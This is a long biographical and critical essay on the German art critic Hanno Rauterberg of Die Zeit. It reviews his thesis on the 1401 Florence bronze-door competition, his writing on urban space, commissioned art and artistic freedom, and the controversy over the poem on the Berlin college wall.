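# Hanno Rauterberg, art historian and arts editor at Die Zeit

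## Who is Hanno Rauterberg, and what is the career at Die Zeit?

Hanno Rauterberg, born in the north German town of Celle in 1967, is an art historian and critic. He is deputy head of the Feuilleton, the arts and ideas section, at *Die Zeit*, a national weekly newspaper based in Hamburg, and writes mainly about art, architecture and urban development. He has also written books on cities, the ethics of art and artistic freedom. *Die Kunst der Zukunft* ("The Art of the Future"), published in 2021, is an essay on the dream of the creative machine, a computer that is an artist in its own right rather than an artist's tool.

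The notice for this book on Suhrkamp's author page *Hanno Rauterberg* opens with programs that paint like Rembrandt or compose like Bach. Engineers can show that a program does this, but whether the result is art, and the program an artist, depends on what one takes art to be. Rauterberg had been writing about that for more than twenty years when the book came out, which is one reason people read him on the subject even though he has no technical training. In *Dialogues for Tomorrow* (2022), a series of public talks by the University of Applied Arts Vienna, he discussed whether artificial intelligence, robotics and genetic engineering threaten art, upgrade it or reinvent it.

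Rauterberg is an editor in the *feuilleton* of Die Zeit. The word is French for "small leaf", and Parisian newspapers around 1800 used it for a part of the page set apart from the political news for theatre reviews and light prose. In German papers it became a separate section, with reviews of books, exhibitions and concerts as well as long essays and disputes about history, politics and morals. English has no settled equivalent. The Salzburg Festival calls Rauterberg's department "the arts and culture section", and the Vienna university calls it "the feature section". Its editors can write about a museum one week and the railways the next, as Rauterberg has done.

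A second recurring term in his work is the autonomy of art, the modern idea that art follows its own standards and serves no outside purpose. For centuries European painters and sculptors worked largely on commission for churches, courts and cities, and their patrons decided much of what they made. From the late eighteenth century, philosophers and artists increasingly held that a work should follow artistic standards alone. On this view, a painting may change someone's politics, but that is not what makes it a good painting. Rauterberg believes the idea is losing influence, and Suhrkamp's summary of his 2015 book *Art and the Good Life* describes a return of the "pre-modern commissioned artist".

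Autonomy in this sense includes more than freedom from censorship. In an abstract for a 2018 talk at the Bayerische Akademie der Schönen Künste, the Bavarian academy of fine arts, Rauterberg named two pressures on artists that don't come from the state. The first is money. Influential collectors and curators often decide what counts as good art, and therefore what museums show, and people judge a picture's value by its price. He thought this problem was worse in the visual arts than in literature or the theatre. The second is a pressing demand for moral rectitude, which some artists give in to even when it means that museums take down or destroy their work.

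### The thesis on the Florence competition

Rauterberg studied art history in Hamburg and Florence from 1989 to 1994, with minors in modern history and sociology, according to the CV on the European Press Prize's page *Hanno Rauterberg*. He received his doctorate in 1995 under Martin Warnke and Hermann Hipp. Warnke was a leading scholar of political iconography, the study of how images express and serve power, and Rauterberg tried this method on a famous contest in art history.

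In 1401 Florence invited sculptors to compete for a pair of bronze doors for the Baptistery, opposite the cathedral. Andrea Pisano had made an earlier pair in the 1330s. The Calimala, the cloth merchants' guild that looked after the building for the city government, wanted a trial relief of the sacrifice of Isaac, the Old Testament story in which God tests Abraham by commanding him to kill his only son. Two reliefs survive, one by Lorenzo Ghiberti and one by Filippo Brunelleschi, who later built the cathedral's dome. The jury had 34 members. Ghiberti won and signed the contract in November 1403, and his doors were installed in 1424.

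Rauterberg's thesis, published as a book in 1996 under the title *Die Konkurrenzreliefs* ("The Competition Reliefs"), is solely about why Ghiberti won. Most art historians no longer thought this a problem, as Volker Herzner (1998) pointed out in his review of the book. In their view, Ghiberti had mastered International Gothic, the elegant style then in fashion across Europe, and was the better storyteller and craftsman. Rauterberg thought politics had decided the matter.

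He starts from the date, 1401, when Florence was fighting Milan without allies, the war had wrecked the city's finances, and there was plague. The danger passed only when Giangaleazzo Visconti, the ruler of Milan, died suddenly in September 1402. Rauterberg argues that a guild ordering bronze doors at such a time was making a political demonstration, against the enemy outside and for calm at home. The Baptistery suited this purpose because it was the church of the city's patron saint and, Florentines believed, a former temple of Mars. The subject, the sacrifice of Isaac, suited it too. In giving up Isaac, Abraham was to give up the future God had promised him, and Florence also feared for its future and hoped for rescue. The city's rulers also taught that a republic depends on citizens' readiness to put their own interests second, which Abraham's obedience could represent.

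Ghiberti's relief combined International Gothic with a study of ancient sculpture, most strikingly in the naked Isaac. While older images show the boy submitting meekly, Ghiberti's Isaac tenses his muscles, turns away from his father and lifts his head to heaven. Rauterberg takes him for a figure of redemption and makes the much bolder claim that he is also Hercules, a patron of the city. On this reading, Ghiberti offered the jury an image of Florence already saved. Brunelleschi kept to pictorial tradition, and Rauterberg supposes that the agitation of his scene displeased a government that feared religious ecstasy in public. Rauterberg ends by criticizing the winner, Ghiberti. He concludes that art had no *Freiraum* (free space) in Florence, that Ghiberti was carrying out a task for the state, and that the hope he offered was also an instrument of rule.

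Herzner rejected almost all of this. He argued that anyone commissioning bronze doors knew the work would outlast the political crisis, so the guild can hardly have meant to influence events with them. He thought it likelier that the Calimala wanted to keep up with the wool guild, which was in charge of the cathedral, a motive Rauterberg had also allowed for. The trial reliefs helped the jury choose an artist, and at first nobody intended to put them on public view. To explain the choice of subject, Herzner preferred the view of Giorgio Vasari, the sixteenth-century biographer of artists, that the story tests everything a sculptor must be able to do. It has clothed and naked bodies, an angel, animals and a landscape, with a quiet scene of waiting servants beside the drama.

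Herzner also asked how Ghiberti could have known what the patrons wanted. Ghiberti was unknown as a sculptor and was working as a painter in Pesaro when friends told him of the contest. Brunelleschi came from a well-connected family and should have heard of any political wishes first. Rauterberg suggests that the friends may have included guild members, but this is a guess. Herzner concluded that there were no such wishes and that each man chose his style freely. He objected most to Rauterberg's reluctance to accept that the jurors might have judged by artistic quality. He argued that Florentines had been discussing the art of their own day since Boccaccio at the latest, and that even a layman could see how much better Ghiberti had handled the servants and their donkey.

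The point about Pesaro seriously weakens the claim that Ghiberti worked to a political programme. It is less damaging to the more modest claim that a hopeful Isaac simply pleased anxious jurors, but Rauterberg argued for more than that. The book's narrower arguments have held up better. Herzner found good reasons in it for thinking that only Ghiberti and Brunelleschi took part, at least in the final round, although Ghiberti himself wrote of six rivals. Oberer (2014), in *Ghibertis Hommage an Brunelleschi*, still refers readers to Rauterberg on the disputed number of competitors and the jury's possible motives.

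### From broadcasting to Die Zeit

Rauterberg was already working as a journalist by the time he completed his doctorate. He did an internship at a radio news agency in Bonn in 1993, then freelanced until 1994 for the Hamburg studio of ZDF, a German public television broadcaster. In 1995 and 1996 he attended the Henri Nannen School in Hamburg, one of the country's best-known journalism schools. His training there included placements at the daily *Berliner Zeitung*, the magazine *Art*, the broadcaster NDR, the news magazine *Der Spiegel* and *Die Zeit*.

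Spiegel-Verlag, the publisher of *Der Spiegel*, hired him in 1997 to develop new projects in digital publishing. It was his only job that had to do with computers, and it lasted about a year, so there is little basis for tracing his later book on creative machines to it. In 1998 he moved to *Die Zeit* as editor for architecture and art.

Rauterberg's promotion to deputy head of the Feuilleton is harder to date. The European Press Prize's CV ends with his 1998 appointment, and the Bavarian academy introduced him as deputy head in 2018, as did the university in Vienna in 2022. The promotion could have come at any time between 1998 and 2018. Sources also disagree about when he was elected to the Freie Akademie der Künste, the Free Academy of the Arts in Hamburg. The Salzburg Festival gives 2006, while the Bavarian academy and the Vienna university give 2007. Short biographies of this kind tend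 to copy one another, so the agreement between two of them is weak evidence for 2007.

### The newspaper articles

In 2017 Rauterberg received the Reporter Award for cultural criticism, which the Salzburg Festival calls the most prestigious award that German journalists can win. The Reporter-Forum's *Reader Kultur 2017* collects that year's nominated texts. The only one by Rauterberg, and so very probably the winner, is "Tanz der Tugendwächter" ("Dance of the Guardians of Virtue"), which *Die Zeit* printed on 26 July 2017.

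Its thesis is that artists are giving up their freedom, often willingly. Rauterberg bases it on three American cases. In St. Louis, the white artist Kelley Walker showed photographs of street battles from the 1960s, which he had coated in white and dark chocolate and printed on canvas. Visitors abused the museum guards, and Black employees drew up a petition. At the Whitney Biennial in New York, Dana Schutz exhibited a painting of the body of Emmett Till, a Black boy of fourteen whom a lynch mob tortured to death in 1955. The artist Hannah Black replied in an open letter that the subject was not Schutz's to treat and that the painting had to go. In Minneapolis, descendants of 38 executed Dakota men besieged the Walker Art Center over *Scaffold*, a wooden structure by Sam Durant about executions in the United States. Durant quickly agreed to its destruction and transferred his rights in the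 work to the tribe.

Rauterberg found the same thinking, without the protests, at that summer's Documenta, the large exhibition of contemporary art in Kassel. Sámi artists had brought reindeer skins and skulls, women spoke about feminism, and a painter without arms spoke about disability. In his view, everyone had been assigned a subject by birth or biography. He argues instead for a universalist idea of art as a free space where anybody may think and try out anything and borrow from anybody else. People who fence off traditions by descent or skin colour may believe they are fighting for minorities, he writes, but they are premodern enemies of art who drag struggles into the museum that belong in parliament. He also expects that once a work has no value of its own, it will have to be justified by the artist's life. Critics had just denounced the American artist Jimmie Durham as a fraud for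 not being Cherokee, though Durham had said in an interview over twenty years earlier that he wasn't.

Rauterberg also blames artists, complaining that many have lost interest in form and use political messages to make themselves look good. If they set out to instruct, he argues, they can hardly object when people judge their art by its virtue. He thinks they would do better to help refugees or found a political party. Otherwise, they should fight for art that may be nasty, sublime, wrong or anything else except correct.

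The article is a polemic, and it offers less evidence than its tone suggests. Rauterberg concedes that nobody had yet reported comparable cases from Europe, and that the protesters did not get rid of Schutz's painting. Towards the end he cites refugees and asylum seekers in Australia who told artists that they were not a resource for anyone's next project, and he allows that the American calls for destruction may be a similar kind of self-defence. That is hard to reconcile with calling the people behind those calls enemies of art. Both the article and the thesis use the word *Freiraum*, and in the article he saw a return of art in service, the condition he had described in the Florence of 1401. He took up the Schutz case again in his 2018 book *Wie frei ist die Kunst*, as the first of five cases.

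"A Celebration of Selflessness", also from *Die Zeit*, is about infrastructure. Germans complain of a lack of money, competence and confidence, and Rauterberg answers that this lack is new. If people in the nineteenth century had been as timid as people are now, he argues, nobody would have built the railway, power lines, gas pipes, sewage works, parks or street lamps. All of it required a collective will and the belief that one has to build today for a world that will look different tomorrow. "Infrastructure sounds like technology, but what is meant is selflessness", he writes, meaning a general willingness to begin things that will benefit only later generations.

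The history is more complicated, because joint-stock companies built many of the first German railway lines, and their shareholders expected a dividend. The argument is stronger when applied to the present, since someone does have to pay now for a bridge or a track that others will use later. It also shows that Rauterberg's sympathies have changed since his thesis. There he distrusted the Florentine rulers' preaching that people should put their own interests second, which he saw as a means of keeping order, but here he wants people to be more willing to do so.

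The article was one of five finalists for the European Press Prize's Public Discourse Award in 2025. One juror in the prize's *Jury Report 2025* (2025) called it timely, given the decline of the German railways and the country's idea of itself as an industrial power. Another read it as a call to see infrastructure again as a social and aesthetic achievement that holds a society together and secures individual freedom. The award went to the Polish writer Katarzyna Boni for an essay on motherhood and the climate crisis.

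## What did Rauterberg argue about art and cities before 2018?

Rauterberg wrote books about buildings long before the article on infrastructure. In 2005, Lars Müller Publishers issued his book on the Holocaust Memorial in Berlin, in English and German, with photographs by Hélène Binet and Lukas Wassmann. The memorial, designed by the New York architect Peter Eisenman, is a field of 2,711 plain concrete pillars in the centre of the city. Germans had argued about it for 17 years, and it cost them 27 million euros. The New York Sun reported in *Sacred Ground, Sullied Ground*, on the day of the unveiling, that Eisenman called it a place with no meaning, though most observers thought the pillars looked like tombstones. The notice for Rauterberg's Munich talk, *Der Markt, die Moral und das Ende der Autonomie*, also lists *Worauf wir bauen* ("What We Build On"), his book of encounters with architects.

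*Und das ist Kunst?!* ("And That Is Art?!"), from 2007, is a guide to judging contemporary art. According to the summary in Edition Argentum's *A quality check*, Rauterberg examines how the market works, discusses ten common errors about today's art and helps readers form their own judgement. He asks how much skill matters, whether art has to be beautiful, and whether it is still enough to exhibit a urinal, Marcel Duchamp's provocation of 1917. The art market was booming at the time. Heuwinkel (2016) recalls in *Das also macht die Kunst* that another publisher brought out guides that year to collecting "between passion and return" and to becoming a superstar artist. In September 2008, Damien Hirst auctioned 223 of his works at Sotheby's as the financial system collapsed.

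Rauterberg thought critics needed better standards too. He argued that Germany should have an academy for art criticism in an essay for a volume that opens with Lehmann's *Zehn Thesen zur Kunstkritik* ("Ten Theses on Art Criticism"). In the same volume, the art historian Wolfgang Ullrich asked whether autonomous art is a danger to criticism. The worry is understandable, because a critic has little to measure a work against if every work sets its own rules.

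### Streets and squares in the digital age

In *Wir sind die Stadt!* ("We Are the City!"), published in 2013, Rauterberg argued that phones and the internet are bringing people back into streets and squares, where they change things themselves without waiting for the planners. He was disagreeing with urban critics, who often complain that the city and its public spaces are dead. The book's subtitle refers to urban life in "digital modernity", his name for the present age.

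One of his examples is the flash mob, in which strangers arrange online to meet in a square, do something together for a few minutes and leave. They need no club or budget, because the internet makes it easy to agree on a time and place, but they still need the square. Rauterberg also writes about guerrilla gardeners, who plant flowers and vegetables on land that isn't theirs, and about people who wrap street furniture in knitting. He sees all this as a sign that residents have come to care less about owning a piece of the city than about leaving traces there.

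Rauterberg (2012) explains the reasoning behind this more clearly in *Die Stadt macht mobil*, a lecture he gave to town planners in Stuttgart a year before the book. He argued that public life is an event and not a condition, so planners can encourage or protect it but can't decree it. The pedestrian zone came from an older belief in order, which gave work, housing, traffic and shopping separate areas. He thought such zones were already disappearing after barely fifty years. He described "shared space" as a sign of what might follow. This is a street without kerbs, bollards, markings, signs or traffic lights, where the only rule is to give way to traffic from the right. Germany has about 20 million road signs, one every 28 metres on average. Rauterberg argued that people who follow signs don't need to notice one another. Without signs, drivers, cyclists and pedestrians have to make eye contact.

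He reported that early trials had produced fewer accidents, and that people got through faster even though cars drove more slowly. But he named no town and gave no figures, and he then told the planners that the symbolism interested him more than the results. The idea also has an obvious weakness, since blind people can't make eye contact and a misunderstanding is far more dangerous for a pedestrian than for a driver. A shared street doesn't depend on digital technology either, so Rauterberg was only drawing an analogy when he called it a "real-time space" and suggested borrowing the term "open space" from the digital world.

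He argued more convincingly that the smartphone greatly weakens the boundaries between private and public and between here and elsewhere, because it lets people work at home and read out-of-print books in a café. He acknowledged that public space was also under pressure. Shopping-mall companies were taking over streets, Hamburg let businesses run some of its squares, surveillance cameras were multiplying, and the internet was splitting one large public into many tribes. Yet he believed that the more of life moves online, the more people want to meet in person. His example was television, which was once thought to isolate its viewers but now drew crowds to giant screens.

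In the lecture, Rauterberg named a general liberalization of habits as a main cause of the change and said digital technology reinforced it. This is more cautious than his book, which argues that new media drive the city's revival, according to Lydia Mitterhuber's (2015) review for the Technische Universität München. The lecture's claim is easier to believe, since beach volleyball on the town-hall square, one of his own examples in Stuttgart, hardly requires the internet.

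Mitterhuber enjoyed the book and recommended it to lay readers, but she found it one-sided. She objected that Rauterberg lists interventions without examining any closely, and that he repeats the first chapter's theses instead of developing them. She also found that the book doesn't explain how a city could steer what its residents start, or make it last. This is a serious gap in a book about urban life, because a flash mob leaves nothing behind and a guerrilla garden survives only until someone stops watering it or the landowner wants to build.

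### The return of the commissioned artist

Guerrilla gardeners act without a commission, but by 2015 Rauterberg thought professional artists were increasingly looking for one. *Die Kunst und das gute Leben* ("Art and the Good Life") (Rauterberg, 2015) starts from the observation that art in the liberal democracies of the West has never been so free, since no school or ideology tells artists what to do any longer, yet artists no longer want this freedom. The art world, he writes, has stopped believing in the autonomous artist, cares little for originality and smiles at the idea of genius.

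Rauterberg explains how art became so free by looking at what people expected of it. In the modern period they hoped for enormous things from art, even the renewal of humanity, but they seldom settled what the word meant and demanded nothing specific. Artists could therefore use any subject, material or technique, and even take apart the idea of art itself, and their work still counted as important. States and patrons founded art schools and museums and paid for prizes, grants and acquisitions. The law protected artistic freedom, but Rauterberg thinks it did so only because people could claim that art was something other than design, advertising or ordinary merchandise.

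He calls the age that follows "post-autonomous", meaning that the modern ideal of self-determination no longer guides art. Postmodernism had already made art less serious. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he argues, people tired of irony and relativism and began to value art more again, both as an investment and for its social uses. In response, artists now want to belong and collaborate more than they want to be independent. He returned to the subject in *Die Kunst der Zukunft*, which has a chapter on how contemporary creative work abandons the ideas of autonomy and authenticity.

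His main example is a queue of several hundred artists outside Deutsche Bank's exhibition hall in Berlin on a freezing morning in late winter 2013. To celebrate the hall's reopening, the bank had promised to show one work by anyone who brought one, amateur or professional, after the well-known curator René Block had looked at it. Some people came at five in the morning, and the queue grew to more than a kilometre. The bank took in about 2,100 paintings and photographs and had to add a second exhibition. The curators covered the walls up to the ceiling, and the first show closed after 24 hours.

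Rauterberg thought the bank had made itself the real artist of the event, with the pictures as decoration for a long party. He remarked that if Hans Haacke, an artist known for exposing the interests behind museums, had staged the same queue, everyone would have admired it as brilliant analysis. He was most struck that the artists didn't mind. They could easily have brought works attacking food speculation, bankers' pay or the financing of weapons, but he knew of nobody who did. They photographed themselves in front of their pictures, however carelessly the curators had hung them. He suspected that the organizers would have welcomed a protest, because it would have made the bank look even more open-minded.

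Successful artists also took commissions from collectors and companies. The collector François Pinault asked Olafur Eliasson to decorate the front of his palazzo in Venice, and Eliasson designed a web of glowing threads. Jeff Koons painted the hull of a giant yacht for the Greek industrialist Dakis Joannou. The Swiss media company Ringier has a different artist turn its annual report into a collector's item each year, and John Baldessari, Maurizio Cattelan, Richard Prince and the duo Fischli & Weiss have all done so. None of these artists needed the money, so Rauterberg concludes that they were helping to redefine artistic freedom, and he calls them commissioned artists in the premodern sense.

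These artists produce status symbols. Others offer their art to a political or social cause, and Suhrkamp describes this type as a creative social worker. Rauterberg treats the two together because both let someone else's purpose shape the work. In his account, art used to promise a world opposed to the existing one, with its own truth, and this promise partly exempted it from ordinary morals. Artists who work for a bank or a neighbourhood project have given up that exemption. Their art is subject to society's norms like anything else, and people may reasonably ask whom it serves.

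Rauterberg argues that even artists who refuse all commissions are affected, because the art world is a community of values. The more the public hears about record auction prices, the more it sees art in general as a luxury for the super-rich, and that reputation extends to independent painters whether or not they sell to billionaires.

### Were artists ever that independent?

All this presupposes that artists were once more independent, though Rauterberg concedes that their autonomy was never pure. Some twentieth-century artists wanted to give up their special status and bring art closer to everyday life. For them, he writes, autonomy meant the freedom to decide what should determine their work. He thinks artists are now deliberately giving up this freedom too.

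The examples don't quite show that. Oehm (2025) recounts in *Kann Kunst autonom sein* that the Greek word *autonomia* first applied to political communities free of foreign rule, and only later to individuals. A state that chooses to sign a treaty is still independent. By the same logic, Koons remained autonomous if he painted the yacht because he liked the idea and nobody told him how. Rauterberg would have to show that patrons change what artists make, but he says almost the reverse about Deutsche Bank, that artists don't have to conform and may be as critical or obscure as they please.

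The bank even benefits from this, because difficult art makes it look enlightened to its clients. Ringier, too, can use art to give an annual report prestige only if people still think artists are more than decorators. The old ideal therefore still matters to the buyers, who are paying for its prestige. This fits Rauterberg's remark that art clings to its old rank, but it makes the change look less like the end of an epoch.

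Other writers have doubted that art ever had an age of independence. Metz and Seeßlen, who have written about art and money, treat it as well known that art's release from church and nobility also created a market with its own masters and servants. But they think today's global art trade has done something new by making the link between art and money much cruder. In an essay on the state of art in the magazine *Kursbuch*, Rauterberg complained of an almost hysterical commercialization and discussed the exhibition Okwui Enwezor curated for the 2015 Venice Biennale, where performers read out the whole of Marx's *Capital*. But Enwezor had also written in the catalogue that the art system had always been in tacit agreement with the interests of capital, which goes further than Metz and Seeßlen. In her review of the *Kursbuch* issue, Heuwinkel asks whether that makes Enwezor a hypocrite or whether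 he was describing a contradiction that everyone in art has to live with.

If Enwezor is right, the decline is at most one of degree. Heuwinkel reports that the world art market had grown sevenfold since the recession year of 1991, which supports a change of degree. The queue in Berlin is weaker evidence, because Rauterberg judges hundreds of mostly unknown artists, including amateurs, by the rebelliousness people expected of artists at the height of modernism. Most painters of that period were not rebels either, and they also wanted to exhibit.

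The premodern side of the comparison is also less certain than Rauterberg suggests, since Volker Herzner had disputed his picture of Ghiberti as a servant of the state. Public commissions can leave modern artists free, too. The German parliament voted for Eisenman's memorial, for example, and the architect still declined to give it a message.

Despite these objections, Rauterberg may well be right about the narrower claim that fewer artists now feel any need to refuse commissions or withdraw from them. Modern artists often took commissions, but the ideal of autonomy gave them a respected reason to say no. In 1958 Mark Rothko agreed to paint murals for an expensive restaurant in New York, and people admired him when he later kept the pictures and returned the money.

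### A new ethos for artists

Rauterberg is dissatisfied with artists who still try to prove their independence by provoking people, which hardly works any more. He is also dissatisfied with those who give up their freedom in order to make art useful, and thinks they mostly end up in contradictions. He thinks both groups have missed an opportunity. Artists who don't make art primarily for its own sake could look for new ways of producing and distributing work, turn to everyday culture and respond to the growing number of people who want to make something themselves. They would have to decide whom they owe something to, and what they can stand up for without betraying their *Eigensinn*, their stubborn independence of mind. Rauterberg doesn't want them to go back to the old ideal, and he says expressly that he isn't calling for an art of virtue either.

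This is a list of possibilities more than a code of conduct, and the last condition restores much of the autonomy he has just declared obsolete. It also leaves room for different conclusions. In the same issue of *Kursbuch*, Heuwinkel reports, Chris Dercon, then director of Tate Modern in London, welcomed the change, saying that ethics separates real cultural achievements from luxury goods and that intelligent artists are now social in a completely new way. The artist Conny Habbel came away from the Venice Biennale unmoved and asked how art could move the world if it couldn't even move her. She thought political artists had come to distrust form, play and magic as distractions from the cause, and that social relevance had become a box to tick on grant applications. Her complaint lends some support to Rauterberg's doubts about useful art.

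If art has lost its exemption from ordinary morals, then the museum employees in St. Louis and the Dakota descendants in Minneapolis were taking part in the negotiation Rauterberg had called for. Yet in 2017 he described people who made such demands as enemies of art, which made his position harder to maintain. He could reply that disputing a work is different from having it destroyed. In the last chapter of his 2015 book, he had already asked how art could keep its openness once it was no longer autonomous.

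## What does "Wie frei ist die Kunst?" say about artistic freedom?

In 2018 Rauterberg returned to the subject in *Wie frei ist die Kunst?* ("How Free Is Art?"), a 141-page essay about disputes at the time in museums, theatres and cinemas. It starts from the puzzle that prominent Germans were talking as if art were in grave danger, although Rauterberg finds artistic freedom as well protected as ever. It is a basic right under the German constitution, and over the years the courts have even extended what people may say and show.

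When a Berlin college decided to paint over a poem on its outside wall, Monika Grütters, the federal government's commissioner for culture, called it a "frightening act of cultural barbarism". When a gallery in Manchester took down a painting of nymphs by the Pre-Raphaelite John William Waterhouse, the art historian Horst Bredekamp saw only a "paper-thin wall" between the present and the thinking behind "degenerate art", the Nazis' name for the modern art they purged from museums. The gallery had put the painting in storage for a few days because of a performance, then rehung it.

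Rauterberg points out that such words come from times when people burned books and persecuted artists, and that nothing of the kind was happening in Western democracies. But he doesn't dismiss the alarm. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional lawyer, wrote that the liberal state depends on preconditions it can't guarantee, and Rauterberg applies this to art. A society grants artists special freedom because it believes that art matters, and no court can make people keep believing it. He thinks that painting over a poem upset so many people because they took it as a sign that this belief was fading.

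### Where the pressure comes from

Rauterberg argues that demands to limit art now often come from people who consider themselves left-wing and progressive, and who had campaigned for decades for freer art. Such demands used to come from churches fighting blasphemy and conservative parties fighting obscenity, both of which claimed to speak for the majority. The newer critics speak for disadvantaged minorities and hold that artistic freedom has always been the freedom of the privileged. Rauterberg calls this a schism in the left-liberal milieu and thinks it causes all the more anxiety because people seldom discuss it openly.

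His judgement that the state was no longer the main worry looks less convincing now. In 2018 he mentioned that right-wing populists might dream of silencing critical artists, but he saw few legal restrictions. APuZ's *Kulturpolitik* (2025), an issue of a journal on politics and history, reports that by late 2025 the head of Germany's Federal Cultural Foundation was warning of a "creeping change". She said that district administrators wanted influence over cultural institutions and that the Bauhaus was under ideological attack.

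Rauterberg also argues that the internet brings together people who take offence at art. Angry individuals have always attacked art, but they acted alone. One visitor to the Louvre threw a mug from the museum's souvenir shop at the *Mona Lisa*. Online, offended people form what Rauterberg calls *Affektgemeinschaften*, communities based on shared emotion. A threatening picture strengthens such a group and gives it something to do, usually petitioning against the picture. One person's gesture can start a worldwide conflict. In 2010 the preacher Terry Jones merely announced in Florida that he would burn copies of the Koran, and several people died in protests in Afghanistan, India and Pakistan.

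Feelings are also hard to argue with. If a visitor finds a painting hurtful, a curator can explain what the painter meant, but the visitor will still be hurt. Rauterberg thinks online forums encourage people to be easily offended rather than perceptive.

Rauterberg then explains why art in particular attracts these conflicts. Modern artists broke rules, and museums gave their strange or offensive works a place in a common history, so the public gradually came to accept more. He calls the art of that period an "agent of opening". In digital modernity, boundaries are weakening everywhere, including those between nations and between the sexes, so an artist who crosses one hardly stands out. People who live with constant change want stability, and they look to art to confirm who they are and who belongs to their group. When a work disturbs them, they try to reach agreement by getting rid of it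 instead of making room for it. Rauterberg admits that museums never lived up to their ideal and always chose works by the values of the day, which makes the contrast between the old consensus and the new one weaker than he needs.

Rauterberg sees a crisis of liberalism behind all this. After 1989 the liberal societies of the West thought they had won the contest of systems, and they complacently came to feel that anything goes. According to Salim al-Hefel's *Freiheit im Reservat* ("Freedom on the Reservation", 2026), Rauterberg concludes that openness turned into relativism, the common culture wore away, and isolated individuals came to accept no authority except themselves. Campaigners know exactly what they don't want, while museums can barely say what their art is for, so a modest protest can feel like an assault on everything. Al-Hefel writes that Rauterberg also thinks the political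 right benefits, because it can now pose as the rebellious defender of freedom.

Rauterberg goes further and argues that the quarrel over a poem is not fundamentally separate from the destruction of the Buddhas of Bamiyan or the ruins of Palmyra. He grants that the destruction is much graver, but says that in both cases people use culture to fight about identity. This comparison is the weakest step in his argument, because the Berlin college held a discussion and then voted, while the men who blew up Palmyra ended discussion by force. It also comes close to the exaggeration he has just questioned in Bredekamp.

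### Schutz, Balthus, Close and Charlie Hebdo

Rauterberg uses one case in each of the five chapters to ask how free somebody or something is. The first chapter is about artists. Before discussing Dana Schutz, whose painting of the murdered Emmett Till he had defended in 2017, he recalls the performance artist Ulay. In 1976 Ulay stole Carl Spitzweg's *The Poor Poet* from the Neue Nationalgalerie in Berlin and hung it in Kreuzberg, a poor district with many immigrants. He soon gave it back. The courts punished him, but the theft helped make his name because people understood it as a criticism of the museum.

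Forty years later Hannah Black, in her protest against Schutz's *Open Casket*, even suggested destroying the picture. Schutz explained that she had painted it as a mother who felt for Till's mother, and critics replied that white and Black motherhood were too different for that. Opponents then demanded that a museum in Boston cancel her solo exhibition. Fernando Matos Oliveira (2019), who retells the chapter in a review for the Portuguese journal *Revista de Comunicação e Linguagens*, concludes that Black's demand, taken literally, would allow museums to show only art that matches the right social origin, gender or ethnicity. That is a good argument against a general rule, but Black was writing about a picture of one lynching victim, and people can object to it without wanting such a rule.

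The question about museums concerns *Thérèse Dreaming*, a painting by Balthus in New York's Metropolitan Museum. A 2017 petition asked the museum to remove or partly conceal the painting because it sexualizes a girl who looks about thirteen. Of the five cases, this one best fits Rauterberg's description of online campaigns. The museum was free to refuse the request and did so.

The chapter on viewers is about the American painter Chuck Close. The National Gallery of Art in Washington postponed an exhibition of Close's work after women who had posed in his studio accused him of making sexual remarks. The paintings were the same as before, and the postponement kept visitors from deciding for themselves whether the accusations changed what they saw. Rauterberg had predicted something like this a year earlier, when he wrote that an artist's life would soon have to justify the work. But a solo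 exhibition also honours the artist, and a museum can't easily show the pictures without honouring the person who made them.

In the last chapter, Rauterberg asks how free freedom itself is. In January 2015 gunmen murdered twelve people, including cartoonists, in an attack on the Paris offices of *Charlie Hebdo*, a satirical magazine that had printed cartoons of Muhammad. Rauterberg sees the dispute over such cartoons as one of the rare points where local quarrels about pictures meet the worldwide conflict over liberal values. The killings also set this case apart from others among the five, such as those of Schutz and Close, who faced protests or lost exhibitions.

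### The poem on the college wall

The fourth case, which raises the question of how free society is, best shows the strengths and limits of Rauterberg's explanation. Eugen Gomringer, a Bolivian-Swiss writer who died in 2025, founded concrete poetry, which relies mainly on the arrangement of a few words. He wrote "avenidas" in Spanish in 1951. The poem combines avenues, flowers and women in different ways and finally adds "an admirer". In 2011 he won the poetry prize of the Alice Salomon Hochschule, a college in the Berlin district of Hellersdorf, and the college painted the poem in large letters on its south wall.

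Students objected to the poem in an *Offener Brief* (2016), an open letter to the rectorate dated 11 April. They wrote that they had used the vacation to look at the poem more closely, and they supplied their own German translation. They welcomed the practice of honouring artists every year. According to al-Hefel's report of Rauterberg's book, they complained that the poem made women into objects and that seeing it daily reminded them that intrusive and sexualizing looks could be anywhere.

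The first half of this is an interpretation, and other readers disputed it. Assheuer (2018), in the *Die Zeit* article *Die Putztruppe von Hellersdorf*, read the admirer as an inner eye searching for new beauty and meaning after the catastrophe in Europe. He thought it took a lot of projection to turn this figure into a sexist brute. The second half is about what it is like to walk past the wall every day, and even the best interpretation doesn't answer it. Rauterberg's point about feelings and arguments helps here.

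The college took almost two years to decide. Vice-rector Bettina Völter explained in *Demokratie, Partizipation und Lernen im Diskurs*, when the newspapers took notice, that the Academic Senate had first called for a competition with a college-wide vote on a new design. Abel (2017) reported in *Poem on Berlin college wall sparks sexism debate* that the president of the German PEN, the writers' association, spoke out for the poem in September 2017. The eventual solution drew on a proposal that Barbara Köhler, another poet who had won the same prize, made at a panel discussion that November. Under the Senate's resolution of 23 January 2018 (ASH Berlin, *Beschluss des Akademischen Senats zur Neugestaltung der Südfassade*), the wall was to show the work of a different prizewinner every five years, with Köhler following Gomringer.

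The rector, Uwe Bettig, called this "a clear commitment to art", according to The Local's *Berlin university outrages artist by erasing his poetry over sexism allegation* (2018). The college also promised a plaque in Spanish, German and English about the poem and the debate, as Gomringer had requested, but he was not appeased. In *Die gewahrte Fassade*, Engelmann (2018) quotes him from the tabloid *Bild* as a victim of "gender theories" and censorship, and remarks that it was odd to see the tabloids champion concrete poetry. The writer Christoph Hein, honorary president of PEN, spoke of "barbaric nonsense", according to Die Zeit's *Ueber diese Wand diskutiert das Land* (2018). In a second article, *Kategorienfehler im System*, Völter listed the charge of censorship among the persistent press claims she thought untenable. Even Assheuer allowed that one could accuse Grütters of overreacting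 to something harmless.

Rauterberg agrees with the college on this point. He writes that nobody banned the poem or erased it for good, and that anyone can still read it in print or online, just not on that wall. Later events support him. In autumn 2024 a text by Maxi Obexer replaced Köhler's poem under the same rule, and ASH Berlin's *Remembering* shows commemorative plaques by the wall with the works of Gomringer and Köhler. Köhler suggested the rule and it removed her own poem too, so it is hard to describe as a campaign against one man, although the college would probably never have adopted it without the students' complaint.

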